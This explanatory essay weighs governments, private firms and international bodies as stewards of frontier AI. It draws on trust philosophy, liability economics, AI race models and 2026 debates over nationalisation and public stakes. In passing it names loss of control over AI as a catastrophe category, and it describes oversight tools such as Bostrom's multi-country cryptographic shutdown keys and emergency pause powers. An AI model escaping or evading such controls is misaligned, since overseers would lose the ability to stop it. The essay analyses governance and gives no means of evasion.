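# Governments, private firms and international bodies as stewards of advanced AI: who can be trusted, and why people disagree

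## Who holds dangerous AI, and what it means to trust them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems on enormous amounts of text, code and other data, and the models can write software, assist research and work through long tasks on a computer. Several developers openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The abilities that make these systems useful also make them dangerous. A model that helps a biologist could also help a terrorist build a biological weapon. A ruler who could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of the army would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Some researchers also expect developers to lose control of these systems, with human extinction as one possible result.

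A steward of AI is whoever owns, operates or has the final say over a dangerous AI capability. The three main candidates are national governments, private companies and international bodies. People who agree about the dangers often disagree about who the steward should be, because they differ over who is likely to abuse the power and who is likely to mishandle it.

### The position in December 2026

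Private companies hold the strongest systems. Three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the most capable models on the market, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can run after downloading their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). These models trail the American systems by some months.

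The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, found that in June 2025 no international organisation was running a frontier AI project, and no national government was either, "at least as far as is publicly known". That qualification deserves some weight because governments have kept major projects secret before. Bostrom points out that during the Second World War only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

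Since Bostrom wrote, the U.S. government has become more involved in AI development without taking it over. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, links the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories with companies and universities to speed up science through AI. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) invited outside groups to help build a family of open-weight scientific models, beginning with Genesis-Science-1. Arcee, an American developer of open-weight models, is doing most of the building. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), it secured the computing power and handles the training. Genesis-Science-1 is not a frontier project, since it is a science model from a company outside the leading three. The leading companies take part in Genesis mainly as suppliers. Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI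 tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (October 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others were contributing AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium.

States can exert control over AI without owning it. Bostrom draws a comparison with the American defence industry, where private companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing make the weapons but the government has a great deal of control. As the main buyer, it can largely dictate terms. It also decides who gets a security clearance and stations its own employees at contractors' plants. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations let it limit what technology companies may share with foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets it require companies to fill its orders first and tell it what they can make. A committee on foreign investment, CFIUS, can block a foreign purchase or strip the buyer of voting rights.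 A government hosting an AI developer could also pass laws to keep a product off the market, or to halt work on more advanced models until the developer met a safety standard.

Other governments have less leverage. They can regulate AI products within their borders, buy shares in AI firms, press Washington through diplomacy and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

### Owner, operator, overseer

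People discussing who "controls" AI tend to conflate three roles. The owner has legal title to the model and the machines, takes the profits and appoints the managers. The operator trains the model, runs it from day to day and has the passwords. The overseer can inspect the work, set conditions and order it to stop. One institution can hold all three roles, but they are usually divided. Lockheed Martin, for example, is owned by its shareholders and runs its own factories, and government officials oversee the work.

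Owning part of a company can also bring little control over it. Alphabet, Google's parent, is publicly traded, but a few people hold the controlling stake. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500, on behalf of millions of savers who don't vote themselves. A nurse whose pension fund holds Alphabet shares is a part-owner of frontier AI but has no practical say in what Google builds.

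The division between operator and overseer is harder to maintain once a model's weights are public. Until release, Arcee operates Genesis-Science-1, and the U.S. Department of Energy has some of an overseer's powers. It reviews data and tests in five stages, including scientific fit and legal rights, before admitting them to the programme (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). After release, anybody with the hardware can run the model, so an overseer no longer has a single operator to stop. That may be harmless for a science tool, but releasing a model that could design a pathogen would end stewardship of it.

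The difference between owning AI companies and overseeing them has mattered in practice in 2026, because American politicians and companies have been discussing public shareholdings. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering stakes in AI companies. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks about such a transfer, and Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) described a wider version in which every leading AI company would give 5% to American public funds. No agreement had become public by November. A stake of that size would bring the government money but very little influence over operations. The government would still be the overseer, but it would lose income whenever it ordered a profitable product off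 the market. Someone who wants the public to share in the gains from AI may accept that conflict of interest, but someone who wants a strict regulator probably should not.

### The designs on offer

Most proposals for the stewardship of frontier AI are versions of six designs.

- In a nationalised project, one government owns the AI and runs its development, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.
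- Under licensed private development, companies build and own the AI, and a government sets the conditions and can stop them.
- In a public-private partnership, a government and a company divide the work and the decisions between them.
- An inspectorate is an international body that checks what others do with a technology but does not hold it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with civilian nuclear material.
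- In a joint project, an international body itself builds and runs the technology, as CERN does with particle accelerators and Intelsat did with communications satellites.
- In designs with no single holder, power is so divided that nobody can use it alone, or else nobody builds the most dangerous systems at all.

These categories overlap. Bostrom's own proposal, the open global investment model, is a form of licensed private development in which people and governments all over the world could buy shares in the AGI company, and the host government would promise not to nationalise it. One of his optional additions belongs in the last category. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres in the United States, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Shutting the company down would take two-thirds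 of those countries acting together.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want constitutional checks and balances among the people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. They count AI systems as a fourth actor in society because of their influence, without claiming that the systems are persons. Their scheme presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave open how it would work elsewhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would rather nobody held dangerous AI for a time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI catastrophe, and propose that countries first build the legal and technical means to stop frontier development everywhere, then stop it until researchers can justify continuing. Such a halt would need a strong inspectorate to monitor chips.

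Nationalising AI development has both advocates and opponents in the United States. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Adam Thierer (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the R Street Institute think tank, treats such proposals as a repeat of an old mistake. He says every big change in communications technology has brought calls for central management in the name of safety. Ackerman distrusts the present owners, while Thierer distrusts the people who would replace them. Neither position makes much sense without some view of what would make anyone trustworthy enough to control AI.

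### Trust as accepted vulnerability

People need to trust a steward of AI only if overseers cannot write every rule in advance and check that operators follow it. Bostrom gives a reason to think they cannot. Drafting a regulation takes months or years, but a fast advance in AI could require new and highly technical decisions within days. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which generals cannot run by issuing codes of rules. The faster AI advances, the more depends on the judgement and character of whoever happens to be in the key posts.

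Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that started most of the modern philosophy of trust, makes this kind of discretion central. For Baier, to trust people is to let them look after something one cares about, with some freedom to decide how. This leaves the truster exposed, and she first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. She distinguished trust from merely relying on someone. Immanuel Kant's walks were so punctual that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have wronged them, since he had never agreed to keep time for them.

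Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* quotes this wording to correct later writers, who often credit her with the view that a breach of trust is always a betrayal. The milder phrase suits institutions better. A regulator that misses a danger through laziness has let the public down, but hiding the danger to protect a minister would be a betrayal. An accident that nobody could have foreseen is bad luck, and neither term applies.

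Baier also thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to bargains between equals, when much trust runs from the weak to the strong, as a child's does. Ordinary people are in roughly that position with whoever holds frontier AI. She proposed testing whether such a relationship is healthy by asking if it would survive each side knowing what the other was relying on. The public's trust in a laboratory would fail this test if it depended on the laboratory concealing its accidents.

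### Hardin and O'Neill on deserving it

The political theorist Russell Hardin put less weight on good will, arguing in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that trust is a judgement about another person's incentives. I trust you in some matter when I think you have reason to take my interests seriously as part of your own, typically because you want our relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, and he opened the book with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which that incentive disappears. An army officer regularly lends regimental money to a merchant, who trades with it and returns it each time with a present. Then the officer learns that he is losing his command and asks for the latest sum back. The merchant, who can expect no more loans, replies that he never received any money.

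Companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and usually voters, so each has a reason to care what the rest of us think. A steward whose AI could do the work of the soldiers and taxpayers might stop needing them, and on Hardin's account we would then lose our grounds for trusting it. A steward's good record while it depends on people is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how it will behave once it no longer needs them.

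Hardin always wrote of trusting someone *to do* something, and whether a steward of AI can be trusted likewise depends on the task. Barnett and Scher separate four catastrophes: loss of control over the AI, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and the locking-in of a bad regime. They rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse, because one government could keep tight control of the technology, but high-risk for the other three. They rate a lightly regulated private sector as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and middling for war and lock-in. These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, not measurements. Still, one could reasonably trust a government to keep a model away from terrorists without trusting it to give up power afterwards.

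In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later work, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that societies should aim for well-placed trust rather than try to rebuild trust in general, since more trust in a swindler helps only the swindler. Well-placed trust means trusting the trustworthy and no one else, which requires evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. For example, she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach infants to read but not to drive the school bus. Surveys of whom people trust with AI therefore cannot settle who ought to have it, though they do help explain which designs people will accept.

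O'Neill also doubts that disclosure works as its advocates hope. Institutions can publish large numbers of documents that outsiders cannot assess, and constant targets and audits may push professionals to focus on satisfying the audit. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. This matters for AI because every serious steward will have to keep some secrets. Publishing model weights or a recipe for a weapon would itself be dangerous, so it is more useful to demand claims that a competent outsider can check than to demand full disclosure.

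### Ability, benevolence, integrity

The most widely used list of what makes a party trustworthy comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster apart from any profit motive, and integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable.

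The definition of integrity requires that the person deciding whether to trust finds the other party's principles acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of someone who rejected that principle. The parts of trustworthiness also vary independently. For example, a brilliant laboratory may care little about outsiders, and a well-meaning agency may have no one who understands the systems.

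Mayer and his colleagues had managers and employees in mind, which raises the old question of whether anyone can trust an institution. An agency has no feelings, so it can bear citizens neither good will nor ill will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in institutions only to the extent that it resembles trust between people. Hardin took the stricter view that, because few citizens know enough about any official to judge that official's incentives, most of what we call trust in government is at best a rough confidence based on past performance. By contrast, *Public Trust* (Townley and Garfield, 2013) holds that trust extends to institutions and to the people in crucial roles within them.

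Katherine Hawley argued in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. She was writing about people, but institutions also have commitments, in laws, charters, treaties and published promises. Kant's neighbours, who are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, could not complain if he slept in, because he had made them no commitment, but citizens can complain when an agency neglects a legal duty, whether or not the agency is capable of goodwill. That seems enough to make trust in institutions literal rather than figurative. Judging an institution's benevolence then means examining whose interests its rules, funders and promotions lead its staff to serve.

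### Designing for knaves

Writers in a rival tradition advise constitution-makers to stop looking for trustworthy stewards. David Hume, in his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim but private interest. He found it strange that this maxim should be true in politics though false in fact. His explanation was that concern for their honour restrains individuals, but restrains them less when they act with a party, because they can count on its approval for whatever serves it. If Hume was right, the decency of the people one meets at a ministry, a laboratory or a UN agency is poor evidence of what the organisation will do.

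In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison argued that a government must be able to control the governed and must also be made to control itself. He wanted each branch to have the means and the motive to resist the others, so that officeholders' ambitions would check one another. Several AI proposals build on this idea. Bostrom recommends his own model partly because the company and the government would each hold a kind of veto, and *The Digital Gorilla* draws explicitly on the separation of powers. Madison's method requires rivals of comparable strength, though, and a branch or firm with sole command of a far superior AI would have none.

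The reply is that treating people as knaves can turn them into knaves. The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws built on distrust weaken the public spirit that leads most people to obey most laws even when unwatched. He cited evidence that Swiss cantons which give citizens more direct votes have less tax evasion, though cantons differ in other ways too. A field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), isolates the effect better. Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt an obligation to the teachers apparently came to see lateness as something they could pay for.

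The opposite policy is what philosophers call therapeutic trust. *Notes to Trust* (McLeod 2020) describes it as deciding to trust someone in order to make them more trustworthy, perhaps on slight evidence. Parents do this when they leave a teenager alone in the house for a weekend, but the likely harm there is small. A mistake with a capability that could kill millions or entrench a dictator might be impossible to correct, so therapeutic trust looks like a bad basis for handing over the final say. Evidence from small fines on Israeli parents also doesn't show how the head of a company worth hundreds of billions would respond to an inspector.

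The crowding-out argument still applies lower down, among engineers and officials. Overseers depend on them to report problems that no inspector would find, and staff who feel that their superiors presume them guilty may report less. Philip Pettit's *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996) suggests choosing people who are disposed to comply, giving them the support and respect that keep them so, and reserving heavy sanctions for the minority who turn out to be knaves. Admirers of strong regulators and admirers of strong companies disagree, among other things, about how to balance this approach with Hume's advice to design institutions as if everyone were a knave.

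### The tests as questions

The tests of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman give a common set of questions for each candidate.

| Candidate | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Can it recruit people who understand frontier AI, and decide as quickly as the technology moves? | Does it serve all its residents or mainly the party in office, and does it count foreigners at all? | Does it obey its own laws when secrecy makes breaking them easy? |
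| Private company | Can it recognise a dangerous model, and keep the weights from a hostile intelligence service? | What does it do when protecting the public would cost it revenue or its lead? | Does it keep its published safety promises once a rival stops keeping them? |
| International body | Can staff from many countries run or inspect frontier systems without leaks? | Does it work for people everywhere or for the member states that pay most? | Will it report a breach by a powerful member? |

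Whether a steward can be trusted depends partly on its role. An overseer needs the skill to catch a concealed training run, which is different from the skill to conduct one, so a body unfit to operate frontier AI might still inspect it well. An operator needs integrity that holds when nobody is watching. Trust also depends on who is asking. An American voter, an Anthropic shareholder and a farmer in Kenya could agree on every fact about the US government and still reach different verdicts on its benevolence, without any of them being mistaken.

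## The case for government control: firms do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe

Advocates of government control see dangerous AI as a form of political power, and they think only states have much practice at keeping political power in check. Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A company whose model could shut down a power grid would hold something close to military force without the constitutional checks placed on an army. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) therefore treats AI as a struggle over sovereignty that the people have to win. A year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars, he argued that only the state has power on the same scale as the AI companies' owners.

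People who hold this view can distrust governments and still argue that citizens can find out what officials do, and remove them, through elections, courts, auditors and legislatures that control budgets. States also already have some relevant systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what a US government project would need to be safe, without endorsing one. One of its examples is CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president, which in its first year cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper also cites a RAND Corporation report that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights without their government's help.

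A government has reason to consider harm to everyone it governs, because the victims vote and the treasury pays for relief. A company's shareholders have much less reason to do so, and the economic argument for government control starts from this difference.

### What a firm can lose

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-maker, such as the harm from factory smoke. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and a safety measure would cut the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to a firm that can lose at most $1 trillion. If it costs $3 billion, the firm has financial grounds to skip it even though society would be better off with it.

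The $1 trillion is a realistic ceiling on a developer's losses. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, and according to the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would each be worth over $1 trillion when they went public. A smaller developer with the same model would have less at stake.

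Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose at most $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and spend too little on its safety. Similarly, an AI developer might train a model that nobody should train, and might train it carelessly.

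### Liability, insurance and reputation

A firm's incentive to take precautions depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose the safety measure above would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, the firm's expected payment falls from $10 billion to $9 billion, so it saves the same $1 billion as before, less than the measure's $3 billion cost. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat the measure as part of proper care, adopting it cuts the expected payment from $10 billion to nothing, so the firm has reason to spend the $3 billion.

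This is a serious argument for leaving AI in private hands under ordinary law. But it depends on courts knowing what proper care was for a technology that changes every few months, and on courts still functioning after a catastrophe. Under the negligence rule, a careful firm also pays nothing towards the remaining 0.9% risk, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should build the model at all.

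Compulsory insurance would address that, because the premium would reflect the expected harm. But Shavell found that this depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can, they charge careless firms more and every firm takes proper care. If they can't, an insured firm has nothing left to lose and may take less care than an uninsured one. In his example, a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy might skip extra inspections that it would have paid for with its own $200 million at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) makes the same distinction. An AI insurer could probably check whether a laboratory locks its server rooms, but judging whether its engineers properly investigated a strange test result is much harder. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim in either case.

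Shavell's other remedies have gaps too. A minimum-assets rule would exclude small developers but not trillion-dollar ones, which still could not pay for a $10 trillion harm. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. Criminal penalties can deter managers whom damages would not, but they place a heavy burden on society. He thought a combination would work best.

Reputation protects against catastrophe less than it seems to, because a firm that loses every customer after an accident loses only the value of the firm, which the $1 trillion already includes. Reputation does more to prevent small accidents, where the lost business can far exceed the damages, and some precautions against small accidents also guard against large ones. Executives and engineers also have a strong personal reason for care, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, but a rival's haste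 could kill them as surely as their own.

### Why two careful firms would both rush

An invented game shows how much damage that last thought can do. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. A catastrophe would cost each firm 100 and society as a whole 10,000. Its probability is 1%, plus 5 percentage points for each firm that rushes. If only one firm rushes, it wins the prize 90% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, less the chance of catastrophe times 100:

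| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 − 1 = 49 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Firm rushes | 90 − 6 = 84 | 50 − 11 = 39 |

Rushing gains the firm 40 in expected prize money and costs it 5 in extra risk, whatever the rival does. So both firms rush, and each ends up with 39 instead of the 49 it would have had if neither had rushed. Society's expected loss rises from 100 to 1,100.

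The externality and the race both matter. A firm would hold back if a catastrophe cost it more than 800, since 5% of 800 is 40, but 800 is eight times the prize and no firm has that much to lose. Both firms would also be better off, by their own standards, if something stopped them both. Company leaders have said roughly this in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Advocates of government control can fairly reply that only a government can make such a slowdown binding.

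### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

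When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth es, where e is the enmity between teams and s is their level of safety. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which reaches zero once μ is as large as en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60%.

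Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Nationalisation could take this as far as a single team, which would have no rival to beat. But the number of teams and their enmity enter the formula only as a product. If two national projects replaced five American and Chinese companies, the risk would fall only if enmity stayed below two and a half times its previous level. Two rival armies might well dislike losing to each other that much more than five companies do.

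Less intuitively, disaster becomes more likely when each team learns its own capability. For two teams with μ and e at 1, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because weak teams skimp on safety to make up for their weakness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two profit-seeking firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. AI companies release new systems every few months, so the newer model seems closer to reality, and it supports the case for a regulator with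 access to unreleased systems.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms sometimes restrain themselves. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen depending on what each firm expects of the other, and a government might be able to shift them toward restraint without owning them. However, firms in this model lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the public's losses were counted too, so some dangers are great enough to justify a slowdown but not to stop the firms from racing.

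A laboratory game gives a rough idea of how much risk a firm must face before it will develop safely. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half, and every unsafe choice raises its chance of losing all its winnings. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if companies must be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is stable only when always developing unsafely carries at least a 51.5% chance of losing everything. Players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option, so a regulator might do well to watch trailing firms most closely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put AI models through the same game and found them more extreme and less varied than people. In the game, only the company that takes the risk can lose its winnings, but a real catastrophe would also harm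 others, so a firm would have less incentive to be careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power each puts into research, they take 69 months and the risk drops to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the model is not independent evidence that AI is that dangerous. Averaging two ways of doing the calculation, Gan attributes 65% of the gap between the two cases to the contest for the lead and the rest to each laboratory ignoring the hazard it creates for the others. If the assumed risk under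 racing is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 44%.

Gan concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan also concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. Both conclusions support government power over the companies, but not necessarily government ownership, since a licence could impose such a limit.

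### Governments race too

Nationalising the American companies would end the race among them but not the one with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They expect states and leaders to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, criticises nations for already putting military control ahead of human welfare. Economists apply the same mathematics to states as to firms, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so an American national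 project might start that race.

Governments may also ignore harm to foreigners, who are most of the people a global catastrophe would hurt. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. If the $10 trillion of harm in the earlier example were spread evenly across the world's population, $420 billion of it would fall on Americans. A government that counted only them would value the safety measure at $420 million, less than half of the $1 billion it was worth to the firm. Harm in dollars would probably follow wealth more than population, though, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. With that share of the harm, the government would value the measure at $2.5 billion, which is more than the firm would but still less than the measure's $3 billion cost.

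The two-player game gives a similar result if two governments replace the firms and each counts its own people's share of the 10,000. Rushing still gains 40. For a country with 4.2% of the world's people, the expected loss is 5% of 420, or 21, so it rushes. The break-even point is 8% of the world's population. China and India, with about 17% each, would hold back, but they would rush if the prize were worth 250 to them. World leadership could easily be worth more to a state than a market is to a company.

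This weakens the claim that governments take account of the whole cost, but they still take account of more of it than firms do. Governments give foreigners some weight, and a disaster that began in an American data centre might hit Americans first. More importantly, governments can sign treaties and inspect compliance, whereas no company can agree a slowdown with China on behalf of its competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants any national project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, and to remain free to abandon the race if it finds that it cannot make AGI safe. It is doubtful that a project founded to beat China would use that freedom.

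### The 2026 calls for public ownership

Licensing could also impose a common pace, so advocates of government ownership need a further argument, and they can draw one from Shavell's point about insurance. A regulator who can't observe how much care a firm takes has the same problem as an insurer who can't. If a model's safety depends on thousands of small judgements inside the laboratory, an overseer will miss most of them, and it may be better if the people making them have no profit at stake. I find this more persuasive than the analogy with bombs, though government managers would also have to observe how much care is taken, and they would face pressures of their own.

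Few of the year's proposals make this argument, and most are about who gets the money. In a June op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argues that the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the returns, as Alaskans do with oil. His plan also bears on safety, because the government could use its voting shares and equal representation on each board to block harmful decisions. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Sam Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to hold equity but could not support 50%.

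Other writers would nationalize AI companies only after a crash. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers bail out the industry, they should own it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders would split each company in two, moving research to something like a national laboratory and running the data centres like a public water utility. They want the resulting models to be open and transparent, which fits badly with Ackerman's view of AI as a weapon. Waiting for a crash leaves the companies in private hands while investors still believe in them, which is when they can afford to race.

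Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. He attacks Anthropic's draft bill, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release does not normally permit smaller harms, but he has a point that the threshold was proposed by a company it would apply to.

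He would use the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic early in 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The act may not allow outright seizure. In the *Youngstown Steel* case of 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. The *Forever Wars* essay suggests using government contracts to push prices close to confiscatory levels, and threatening to add justices to the Supreme Court if the Court objects. People who trust the state because courts restrain it should be uneasy about that threat.

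The constitutional objection also applies to Senator Sanders's plan. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking half the stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The *Washington Examiner* valued half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, so compensation would be very expensive. Somin also compares the control the plan would create with President Trump's interventions in industry. Whichever administration was in office would hold the board seats. Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan*, reported Bloomberg's view that Trump's version would make George Orwell blush.

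Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who compared AI with nuclear technology. He argues that inspectors can restrict access to uranium but not to AI, because AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. He concedes that the comparison has some force for the most capable models, but says it has none for the thousands of firms that build applications on them. He also warns that a state would build AI more slowly. Those persuaded by the race models will see slower development as a benefit, at least until a foreign rival pulls ahead.

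Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left, arguing that companies designed AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that changing the owner would not change the design. Nationalization might not make AI safer either, because a national project ordered to reach AGI before China would keep much of the haste that made private ownership dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to block the training of a new model, and that staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. She warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving development with private firms.

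## The case for private firms under law: why states serve narrow interests too

The economic argument for government control compares real companies with a government that weighs every citizen's losses. Public choice theorists doubt that such a government exists. They assume that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as people do in markets, and they expect governments to often serve small groups at everyone else's expense. If they are right, moving AI from a company to a ministry replaces one set of self-interested managers with another. It might then be better to leave AI with companies and hold them to general laws.

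### Why ten firms can beat 100 million households

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often win. Suppose a rule would bring ten firms $1 billion each and cost 100 million households $100 each. If one firm could raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points by spending $50 million on lobbying, its expected gain would be $100 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign even though the other nine would benefit for free. A household that thought its letter had a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the rule would expect to save a hundredth of a cent by writing it.

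The households could fight back by each giving a dollar to a consumer group, which would then have $100 million. But few would give, because a household gets the same protection whether or not it pays. The firms would lobby just as hard if the rule cost each household $500. The public would then lose $50 billion so that the firms could gain $10 billion, and a letter would still be worth only a twentieth of a cent to the person writing it.

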